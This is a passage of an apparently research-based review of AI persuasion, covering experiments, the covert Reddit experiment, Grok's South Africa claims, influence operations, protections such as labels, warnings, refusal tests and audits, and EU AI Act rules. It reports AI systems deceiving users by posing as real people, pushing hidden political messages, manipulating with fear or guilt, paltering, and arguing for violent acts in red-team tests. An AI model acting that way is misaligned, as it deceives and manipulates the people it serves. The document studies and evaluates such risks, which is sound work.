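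Even a very persuasive chatbot can't do much with so few people. Suppose it moved each of the 73 by 13 percentage points, as the AI did in the experiments with champion debaters. The average movement across all 8,000 would be

13 × 73 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 0.12 percentage points

A campaign would have to pay to contact all 8,000 to get that result, unless it could tell in advance who would agree to talk.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 midterms that used a chatbot to text voters. Only 1.7% of them replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would lead to 170 to 340 conversations of that length.

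The cost of getting people's attention also reduces AI's price advantage. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. AI is still cheaper, but by much less than the near-zero price of the conversation alone would suggest.

Health services face the same problem when they approach people who haven't asked for help. The problem is smaller when people come to them, and in the Chinese vaccination trial most of the parents offered a chatbot used it.

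### Persuasive language that nobody asked for

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined whether chatbots might influence people without being told to. The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They took the opening questions from popular Reddit posts about politics, marketing and mental health, and from posts asking for simple explanations. They also prompted a model to play the user, who might argue, vent or ask for more facts. They told the chatbot to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it hardly any instructions in the others.

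An automated system searched replies to Reddit posts for 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one in 99.96% of the replies from models that had no instruction to persuade, compared with 63.4% of the most popular human replies to the same posts.

The category is very broad, so this finding is less alarming than it sounds. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human ones. A chatbot explaining why the sky is blue will usually give reasons, which counts as a persuasive technique by this standard. Long replies also have more room for techniques than short comments do. The human replies relied more on negative emotion and personal experience, and only they contained threats.

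The models offered encouragement in 53% of replies in conversations about mental health, compared with 20% of replies overall. The encouragement might make a distressed person more willing to follow the advice given with it, whether that advice is good or bad.

The audit describes only the chatbots' output. The users were simulated and had no beliefs to change, and the models had no side to argue for. The audit shows that persuasive techniques are normal in chatbots' replies, so it would be hard to detect a covert campaign by counting those techniques alone. An auditor would do better to compare what a chatbot argues for with what it argued for a month earlier.

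### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-known cases of AI persuasion in public are evidence of very different things.

| Case | Output | Reach | Changed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's claims about South Africa, 2025 | Political claims in answers to unrelated questions | Users who happened to ask Grok something that day | No measurement |
| Covert experiment on Reddit | Arguments from accounts posing as people | Members of a forum for changing one's mind | More often than with nearly all human users |
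| Five operations in OpenAI's first report | Posts, and replies to the operations' own posts | Almost no real audience | No measurement |
| Fake accounts supporting Nvidia | Posts from hundreds of accounts | Unclear | No measurement |

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball and sinus treatments, according to Velez and colleagues. Conversations rarely give a chatbot a natural opening for persuasion, but Grok raised the subject whether or not there was one. This was so conspicuous that users and newspapers noticed at once.

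Nobody measured whether the claims convinced anyone, so the episode is weak evidence that a chatbot's maker can change people's beliefs. It is good evidence that a chatbot can begin giving the same political message to a great many users overnight. A less obvious version might have lasted much longer, though the basic-income experiment suggests it would have had less effect on each person.

The clearest case of AI changing beliefs outside a laboratory is an experiment on Reddit. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's human users. When paid raters judged similar arguments by GPT-4o for OpenAI, the model ranked only around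 the 78th percentile.

The AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. These posts fail the tests of truthfulness and openness, and the people who answered them hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. The researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry.

Linch argues that the deception makes the result more realistic, because anyone who used AI to manipulate people would lie as well. That seems right about the methods, since laboratory experiments rarely let an AI invent a life story. But the setting was unusually favourable because the forum's members had stated their opinions and asked strangers to challenge them, so the AI already had their attention and a description of what they believed. The same accounts would have had a harder time in a forum about football. It is also unclear how long the changes of mind lasted.

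Influence operations are secret campaigns, often run by governments, to change opinion through fake accounts or websites. They have tended to fail because they reach few people. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five of them, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads. Many of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

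That report dates from 2024, and newer models can do more of the work. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests of whether the company's models could plan and run a multi-step campaign without human help. With their safeguards removed, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks, though they would still have needed a good deal of human direction. Completing such tasks increases an operation's output without giving it an audience.

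More recently, the Midas Project, a group that monitors technology companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that these accounts changed anyone's mind, but does not measure this. The accounts may also have been meant to convince politicians that the policy is popular. Hundreds of accounts making the same point could do that even if no single post persuaded a reader.

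### The dispute over real-world influence

Tadepalli and Simon think AI is less persuasive in practice than the laboratory results suggest. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part and expects the difficulty of getting people's attention to limit AI's influence "for good and ill". Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its effects would be visible by now. Linch similarly rates current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in general, even though it has beaten experts in experiments.

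Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on adverts made with AI, and Republicans spent about 90% of it. If the adverts had changed many minds late in the campaign, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. If AI adverts had won Republicans one extra point, an error of four points in the other direction would have hidden it. The polls would also have included any voters the adverts had persuaded before the pollsters called. And adverts made with AI's help are still adverts, so their failure is weak evidence about conversations with AI.

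The absence of visible effects is more convincing when researchers have looked for them with a control group, as Velez and colleagues did. Their result is the best support for the sceptics, but it also lends some support to the other side, because the effect, though tiny, was probably not zero.

Small effects can matter when they reach enough people. Suppose 10 million voters use a chatbot whose maker secretly favours one side, and 1% of them vote differently as a result, as in the imaginary referendum. That would change 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. But 1% is probably too high, and the true effect could easily be zero. Every participant in the experiment heard arguments against their own view, whereas many of the people a company tried to persuade would already agree with it. Unpaid users would also probably give the chatbot fewer chances to persuade them.

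Free Systems similarly argues that even a small share of a vast number of conversations reaches many voters. Facebook's executives used to say that politics made up only about 6% of what people saw there, yet many people believed that Facebook could affect elections.

The argument about a few firms' control doesn't depend on AI being more persuasive than a person. Unlike a campaign, the company behind a popular chatbot already has an audience, and it can use a few lines of text to change what the chatbot tells everyone. Its users may have no other source to compare it with. The commentary on the *Science* feature raises this worry about a future in which people search, shop and follow politics through a single AI, though it adds that people have often overestimated the power of new media.

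The stealth experiment suggests that such a company would have to choose between discreet and effective persuasion. This trade-off gives users some protection, but it depends on their having alternatives and on outsiders checking what chatbots say. A firm with a near-monopoly would lose fewer customers by annoying them.

Others think the debate about whether AI is persuasive enough has gone on too long. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the first version of their paper on champion debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) concluded that what matters now is how, where and on whose behalf people use AI's persuasive ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, agrees that society will have to make choices about it. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells some of the most persuasive models. The UK AI Security Institute is more cautious and calls the real-world impact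 uncertain.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. The sceptics are describing the present, when few people discuss politics with chatbots, while their opponents mostly worry about what will happen as more people do. Both could be right. Election conversations rose ten-fold between September and Election Day, so an average from a quiet month can understate how often people turn to chatbots when they are about to decide, which is when persuasion matters most.

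Minor elections may be the first place to look for AI persuasion. Anthropic found that people asked Claude to compare the choices, or to decide for them, far more often in contests such as judicial races and ballot measures than in others. Voters in these contests often have no settled opinion, hear little from either side and have raised the subject themselves, so the obstacles that made the stealth chatbot fail are largely absent. There is little evidence yet on how much a chatbot's answers change their votes. Elliott Ash and colleagues have studied a chatbot for voters called BallotBot, but a commenter at Free Systems thinks the study was too small to detect an interesting effect or rule one out.

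## Tests of protections against misleading AI

Some protections, such as labels and warnings, are aimed at the user, and others, such as training the model to refuse, change the model itself. Either kind could also weaken helpful persuasion. A warning that makes a voter doubt a slanted chatbot might also make a smoker doubt sound advice about nicotine patches. A full test would measure the effects on both misleading and helpful persuasion, but most studies have measured only one.

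### Labelling text as AI-generated

The simplest protection is to tell people that an AI wrote what they are reading. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

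The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, whatever the label. The AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). It also made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. But the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so the experiment can't show whether a label helps people notice false claims.

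Labels don't seem to work in conversation either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They all used the same chatbot but saw different information about it.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
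| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

One explanation is that people learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. That can't fully explain the result, because labelling made no difference even in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, where only 31% of the people who read an unlabelled message thought an AI had written it.

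Labels that disclose the use of AI probably do little to weaken helpful persuasion, since debunking in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* worked whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. A review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes a study in which people liked vaccine messages less when the label named an AI rather than an authority such as the CDC, but liking a message is a poor guide to its effect.

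### Disclosing the aim

The disclosure that halved the chatbot's effect quoted its instructions, including the side it would argue, its method and an order to hide its goal. People who read this argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also sent slightly more messages than the group with no label, so the smaller effect wasn't just due to people leaving early.

They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments with good reasons to use a persuasive chatbot might face the same reaction. But an honest health service would not order its chatbot to hide its goal, and reading that order may have caused much of the reaction. In *Just the Facts*, disclosing the AI's aim made no clear difference to debunking. Suspicion may also weaken strong evidence less than it weakens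 a one-sided case for a policy.

Disclosure depends on the deployer telling the truth. A fraudster who disguises a sales bot as a stress coach won't publish its instructions, so someone else would have to check them. The effect of disclosure may also wear off as people get used to it.

### A short lesson about AI

A general warning doesn't need the deployer's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, wrote a warning that was a few sentences long. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, for instance by emphasising one side of an issue.

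In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a warning just before an AI tried to change their political views. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, and a third group read the warning and also learned which side Grok would argue. That extra detail made no clear difference.

Overall, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). But the average reduction was about 2 points out of 100, only a quarter of the average change of about 8 points without a warning. The two results probably differ because the averages give the two experiments different weights, but the mismatch makes the 48% figure less certain than it looks.

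These figures may also understate how well the warning worked. The AI nearly always argued against people's starting view, so some of the change was probably the usual drift towards the middle of the scale, which no warning would prevent. There was no group with a neutral chat to measure that drift.

Trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance. This is encouraging, but the warning could still weaken helpful persuasion, because people might trust AI as much as before yet discount a particular piece of good advice. Orchinik and Rand didn't test the warning on an AI that was correcting a false belief or helping someone change a habit, and they say future work should look at helpful persuasion. They also measured the warning's effect within minutes, so a lesson at school might not protect someone who uses a misleading chatbot a year later.

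### Warnings of political bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured the harm a warning can do. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to talk them out of that view.

Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources on the other side of politics. A stronger version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the party the participant opposed.

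| Warning | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Light | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strong | 0.86 | 28% |

With the strong warning, 22% of people completely gave up the misconception, compared with 34% without a warning. Trust in chatbots fell slightly (by 0.10 SD), as did people's willingness to have an AI challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 SD).

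People who read the strong warning wrote more and argued more. Tomaino's experiments suggested that arguing back makes people harder to persuade, and in this study it also made them less likely to accept corrections.

Democrats and Republicans read opposite warnings about the same chatbot. The warnings can't both have been fair, yet there was no clear difference in how well they worked. A politician could therefore make an accurate chatbot less persuasive just by calling it biased. This is a particular problem for vaccination, where a health agency may most need to reach people who already distrust it.

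The experiment didn't include a slanted chatbot, so it can't show how well a bias warning protects people from one. A better test would be to give the same warning to people before they talk to either an accurate AI or a misleading one. A good warning would reduce the misleading AI's effect much more than the accurate one's.

### Does the model try to persuade?

Warnings leave the chatbot as it is. Developers can also train models to refuse harmful requests, and the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE) tests whether they do. It comes from a team led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, describe how it works:

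1. The testers choose one of 600 statements. Some are trivial, such as "cake is better than pie", while others are conspiracy theories or calls to commit serious crimes.
2. They instruct the model to persuade a user of the statement.
3. A second model plays the user, who starts out firmly opposed, with a belief of 0 to 20 out of 100.
4. The two models talk for three rounds.
5. For each reply, one automated judge checks whether the model refused and another decides whether it tried to persuade.
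6. The attempt rate is the share of replies that tried to persuade, usually counting only the first reply in each conversation.

APE measures whether a model tries to persuade, rather than whether it succeeds, because it would be unethical to test success by trying to persuade real people to commit terrorism. The automated judge agreed with the majority verdict of three researchers on 84% of a sample of replies. It was much worse at grading the strength of an attempt, so each reply is scored only yes or no.

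The 2025 tests exposed a gap in the models' safeguards. GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with acts such as violence and trafficking, but tried to persuade someone else to commit them in 59 of 100 cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from the next round of tests.

| Model | Attempts on clearly harmful topics |
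|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, set to reason briefly | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, set to reason at length | About 25% |

These results date from February 2026, and the companies have since released newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that a developer can nearly eliminate this behaviour without making a model less capable overall. Gemini's rates rose and fell sharply between releases, so a good result for one version is a poor predictor of the next version's result.

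A near-zero rate on violent crime also offers little reassurance about health misinformation, which has more in common with conspiracy theories. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to promote them only about 15–20% of the time. Open models may be no better. Begmuratov's *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs* found that four of them promoted conspiracy theories in 85–100% of cases. Further training can also remove a model's refusals.

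APE tests only models that are told to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) describes a version of the test without that instruction. In it, a small open model never tried to persuade on the most harmful topics, even when the researchers altered its internal workings to make it behave more like an "evil" character.

Every model in the 2025 tests argued for the harmless statements, so the models weren't refusing to persuade in general. But those statements concerned trivial matters, such as whether cake is better than pie. APE has no separate category for persuasion that is both beneficial and consequential, such as encouraging a parent to vaccinate their child, where an overcautious model would do the most harm.

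### Google DeepMind's tests of manipulation

Google DeepMind tests how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people. Akbulut and colleagues ran the company's largest set of studies, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and fictional food supplements.

1. Each person rates their view from 0 to 100.
2. They either talk to the model for at least five rounds or read one-sided information cards.
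3. They rate their view again. Someone who began on the opposite side counts as changed if they cross the midpoint. Someone who began neutral or in agreement counts if their view becomes stronger.
4. They get a chance to act on their view, for instance by giving up part of a bonus.
5. The researchers compare the two groups using an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of changing with the AI ÷ odds of changing with the cards

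6. Separately, another model searches the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency.

Gemini 3 Pro used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate. It still did so in 8.8% of replies when it had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. On policy, the two versions were about equally persuasive, and both were more persuasive than the cards.

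Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's views. A developer might therefore be able to train a model to avoid those tactics without losing much helpful persuasion. But the version told to manipulate changed more people's minds about supplements, and none of these studies tested a model before and after such training.

Results for one subject or country did not predict the others well. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version told not to deceive was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's views. The model's safeguards on health might explain this, or the health cards, which contained invented reviews, might have been unusually convincing. Results from India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

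Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the level at which the company would investigate further. If 20% of people changed their minds after reading the comparison cards, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% did so after talking to the AI. Other developers run similar checks, such as the one in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

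A test with too few people can make a model look safer than it is. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 participants that found no significant difference in effectiveness between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the newer model used manipulative tactics more often. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled. The study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this increase, so it is weak evidence that the newer model was no more persuasive.

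The odds ratio also doesn't distinguish manipulation from good arguments. A model that explained investments clearly could score as high as one that frightened people. Lowering the score would be a mistake if it meant making honest explanations less convincing.

### Asking the same questions over time

Tests before release can't detect changes a company later makes to its chatbot, as when Grok suddenly began to bring up South Africa. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuing checks. A single audit, such as the test of seven chatbots for political bias in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, can detect a slant but can't show when it appeared. Such a slant can affect users. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which people who used a partisan chatbot were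 more likely to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched its bias.

An auditor could detect changes in a chatbot's answers by asking it the same questions every week. The auditor would need to ask each question many times because the answers vary. Suppose a chatbot favours a ballot measure in 50 of 100 answers in September and 60 of 100 in October. That difference could easily be chance, but 500 and 600 out of 1,000 would be strong evidence of a real change.

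Audits could also pick up subjects that a chatbot keeps raising. The stealth chatbot that Velez and colleagues built mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have a good chance of seeing at least one mention:

1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

One mention would prove little, since any chatbot might occasionally bring up basic income. The auditor would need to be looking for that subject and to know how often the chatbot raised it before.

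An auditor who sees a chatbot's answers change can't tell why from the answers alone. The company might have introduced a bias, corrected one, or updated the model with new facts. An auditor with a new account could also miss what the chatbot tells someone whose history it has stored for months, and a company could learn to recognise the audit questions. Questioning the public version of a chatbot also wouldn't uncover the private instructions that a fraudster gives the same model.

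### Why checking claims misses paltering

Fact-checking each answer would catch invented evidence but not paltering, as in the chemtrails example. A chatbot could truthfully tell a mother that some teenagers faint after the HPV vaccine, that American officials have received thousands of reports of health problems following it, and that most HPV infections clear up on their own.

But the chatbot leaves out that teenagers also faint after other injections, that anyone can file a report whether or not the vaccine caused the problem, and that the infections that don't clear up can lead to cancer.

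An auditor could instead ask doctors to list the facts a parent needs about a vaccine, then count how often the chatbot mentions each one over hundreds of answers. One omission might be innocent, but a chatbot that almost always gives the risks and almost never the benefits is misleading people. Such a list is easier to make for vaccines than for politics, where experts may disagree about which facts belong on it.

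The table compares the protections, including the truth constraint from the conspiracy experiments. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed here measured it.

| Protection | Harm it addresses | Measured effect | Cost to beneficial uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Not knowing that an AI wrote something | No clear reduction in persuasion | Little sign of any in debunking |
| Disclosing aim and instructions | Hidden campaigns | Shift in views cut from about 13 points to 6 | Small or none in debunking; campaigns may lose goodwill |
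| Short AI-literacy warning | One-sided political persuasion | Shift in views cut by about half | **Untested**; no clear loss of trust in AI |
| Political bias warning | Slanted chatbots | **Untested** on a slanted chatbot | Truthful correction 23–28% weaker; slight loss of trust |
| Training models to refuse | Incitement and other extreme persuasion | Attempts near zero in two models, up to about 90% in another | None on trivial topics in 2025; **untested** for health |
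| Truth constraint | False claims | Promotion of conspiracy theories about 60% weaker | Little or none in debunking |
| Training out manipulative tactics | Guilt trips, fearmongering and similar pressure | **Untested** | **Untested** |
| Repeated outside audits | Slant that a company adds or fails to notice | **Untested** | **Untested** |

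## How law and company rules treat persuasion

AI companies can leave out any of these protections unless a law or their own rules require them. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on AI manipulation. It bans some manipulative systems and requires developers of the most capable models to assess wider risks. Companies also have their own rules about which capabilities to test for and what customers may do with their models.

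### What the EU ban covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act has applied since February 2025. It bans an AI system that meets four conditions:

1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
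4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats the causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm as a fifth condition.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this ban, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The amendments added two bans unrelated to persuasion, on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026.

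The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets each condition. They aren't binding, but national regulators are likely to follow them. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

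The European Commission reads the word "purposefully" broadly, so a model that learned manipulative tactics because its training rewarded them can break the rule even if nobody intended the manipulation. Incidental manipulative behaviour doesn't count, as long as the developer took suitable precautions against serious harm.

Deceptive techniques include giving people false or misleading information with the aim or the effect of deceiving them. Language models' ordinary errors may not count if the company has warned users and built in safeguards. This exception doesn't cover systems meant for sensitive areas such as health and elections, so a stop-smoking chatbot that invents facts about nicotine patches is less likely to be excused. The European Commission also cites a consumer-law ruling that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the customer's decision.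 Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, could therefore count as deception.

The third condition is that the effect on behaviour must be substantial. Regulators normally consider how the system would affect an average member of the group it targets, but if it tailors its messages closely to each person, they can consider its effect on a particular individual instead. A likely effect is enough, so regulators don't have to wait until someone has been misled.

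The last condition, significant harm, excludes the most cases. The main kinds of harm that count are physical, psychological and financial. Regulators judge whether a harm is significant by its severity, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. *Regulating the Unseen* (Denemark, 2025) calls the idea of significant harm ambiguous. This ambiguity matters most for disinformation, which may harm each person only slightly.

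### The quit-smoking chatbot

The European Commission's *Recital 29* page gives an introductory passage, called a recital, that helps courts interpret this ban. According to the recital, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards, for example by obtaining the patient's explicit consent. Also under the recital, ordinary advertising that complies with the law isn't harmful manipulation in itself.

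A chatbot that a clinic offers to help patients quit smoking fits the description of medical treatment well. A wellness app with no clinician behind it might not, but it can still rely on consent. According to the European Commission, software that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language isn't manipulative if it is open about what it does and the learner freely agrees to it. But a smoker who has only agreed to get help quitting hasn't agreed to subliminal messages.

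The European Commission also discusses a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It considers this chatbot outside the ban because the long-term benefits of quitting outweigh any discomfort and stress it may cause, so significant harm is unlikely. This reasoning doesn't depend on consent. By contrast, a well-being chatbot that pushes people to exercise without rest or water would break the rule if someone could foreseeably have a heart attack, even if its maker meant well.

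The table applies the conditions to the three chatbots from the earlier thought experiment, the Commission's subliminal example and a covert political chatbot. Only the second row contains the Commission's verdict. Regulators would have to judge the others case by case.

| Chatbot | Banned technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm? | Under Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest quitting counsellor | No | No | No | Allowed |
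| Quitting chatbot with subliminal messages | Yes | Probably | No | Allowed |
| Counsellor that exaggerates the risk of cancer | Yes | Probably | Only if the fear does serious damage | Probably allowed |
| Nicotine seller posing as a stress coach | Yes | Yes | Probably, if she stays dependent for years | Probably banned |
| Covert political chatbot | Probably | Intended, but perhaps too small | Unclear | Probably allowed |

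The frightening counsellor probably falls outside the ban, even though it lies to the smoker and ignores her requests to stop. Other laws may still apply to it. EU consumer law, for instance, prohibits misleading and aggressive business practices even when they cause no significant harm, so it could cover the nicotine seller even if the smoker cancelled her order after a month.

### The covert political chatbot

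A company might secretly instruct its chatbot to favour one side in an election, much as Velez and colleagues did with basic income. Hiding the aim would probably make this a manipulative technique. The effect is harder to establish, because eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved "votes" by about one percentage point, which may have been chance. Intending to distort people's behaviour can satisfy the third condition, but significant harm must still be likely.

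A changed vote isn't a physical, psychological or financial injury to the voter. The European Commission accepts that such injuries can combine with broader harms to society, and notes that the Act aims to protect democracy. A regulator could use this to argue that a covert campaign harms voters as a group, but the argument is much weaker than one against a chatbot that encouraged political violence.

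A separate EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, may help more. Advertisers can use personal data to target people online only if they collected it from those people and have their explicit consent. They must also disclose that a message is a political advert and explain any use of AI in targeting it. These rules fit a campaign that pays for a persuasive chatbot, but it is less clear how they would apply to a company that slants its own product without anyone paying for an advert.

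The AI Act also has transparency rules, in Article 50, which took effect in August 2026. Developers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI. In the experiments on disclosure, telling people this, as the rule requires, made no clear difference to persuasion, but revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect.

The Act's duty to support AI literacy covers a company's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf. It doesn't require companies to give users the kind of short warning that reduced political persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's tests. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the 2026 amendments also weakened the duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures that help staff learn.

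### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The ban applies to particular systems and uses, but the Act also has rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which can power thousands of products. Developers of these models must deal with systemic risks, meaning risks that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies can show that they are complying by following a voluntary code, which had 29 signatories by February 2026, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

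According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The risk is greater in long conversations and where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

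This definition fills some of the gaps in the ban, because it covers beliefs as well as decisions and applies even if no individual suffers significant harm. The code also treats a model's number of users as a source of risk, which fits the evidence that reach matters as much as persuasiveness.

A signatory has to work out how the harm might happen, test the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable and add safeguards until it is. The European Commission sets several standards for the tests:

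- Testers should get as much out of the model as a realistic wrongdoer could, for instance by retraining it.
- They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- The results should be a fair guide to what happens outside the test.
- Outside evaluators should also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

The third standard is the hardest to meet for manipulation. Conversations with paid participants measure how persuasive a model can be, but the stealth experiment showed that this poorly predicts the model's effect in ordinary use. The signatories and the Commission are still working on the problem. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting about which realistic scenarios to test, such as chatbots or mass-produced content. In July 2026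 the signatories and the Commission discussed supplementing pre-release tests with data from models already in use, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomes the inclusion of democratic processes but criticises the definition as too abstract. It wants the code to name specific threats to elections, such as fake calls that discourage people from voting. Such a list would make tests easier to design and compare, though companies might then test only for the threats on it.

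Companies must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. They have 10 days after learning that their model was involved in a death, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. This requirement fits cases such as a chatbot talking a user into self-harm, but a slow change in what millions of people believe may never produce an incident to report.

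### Company risk frameworks

The largest developers also publish frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks differ greatly from one another in how they treat persuasion.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made persuasion one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The company removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out that a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

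Persuasion fits the last two criteria poorly. Propaganda is much older than AI, and most of a conversation's effect on political attitudes fades within months. But an election decided by a temporary change of mind is very hard to undo, and someone who gives their savings to a fraudster may never get them back.

One critic, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks it is still learning to measure. The critic had considered the inclusion of persuasion a strength of the old framework that other companies' frameworks lacked. The objection is reasonable, since uncertainty about how to measure a risk is a reason to study it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its existing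 usage rules.

Harmful manipulation has since reappeared in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the EU code and a Californian law. The document sets severity levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand, for instance against influence operations.

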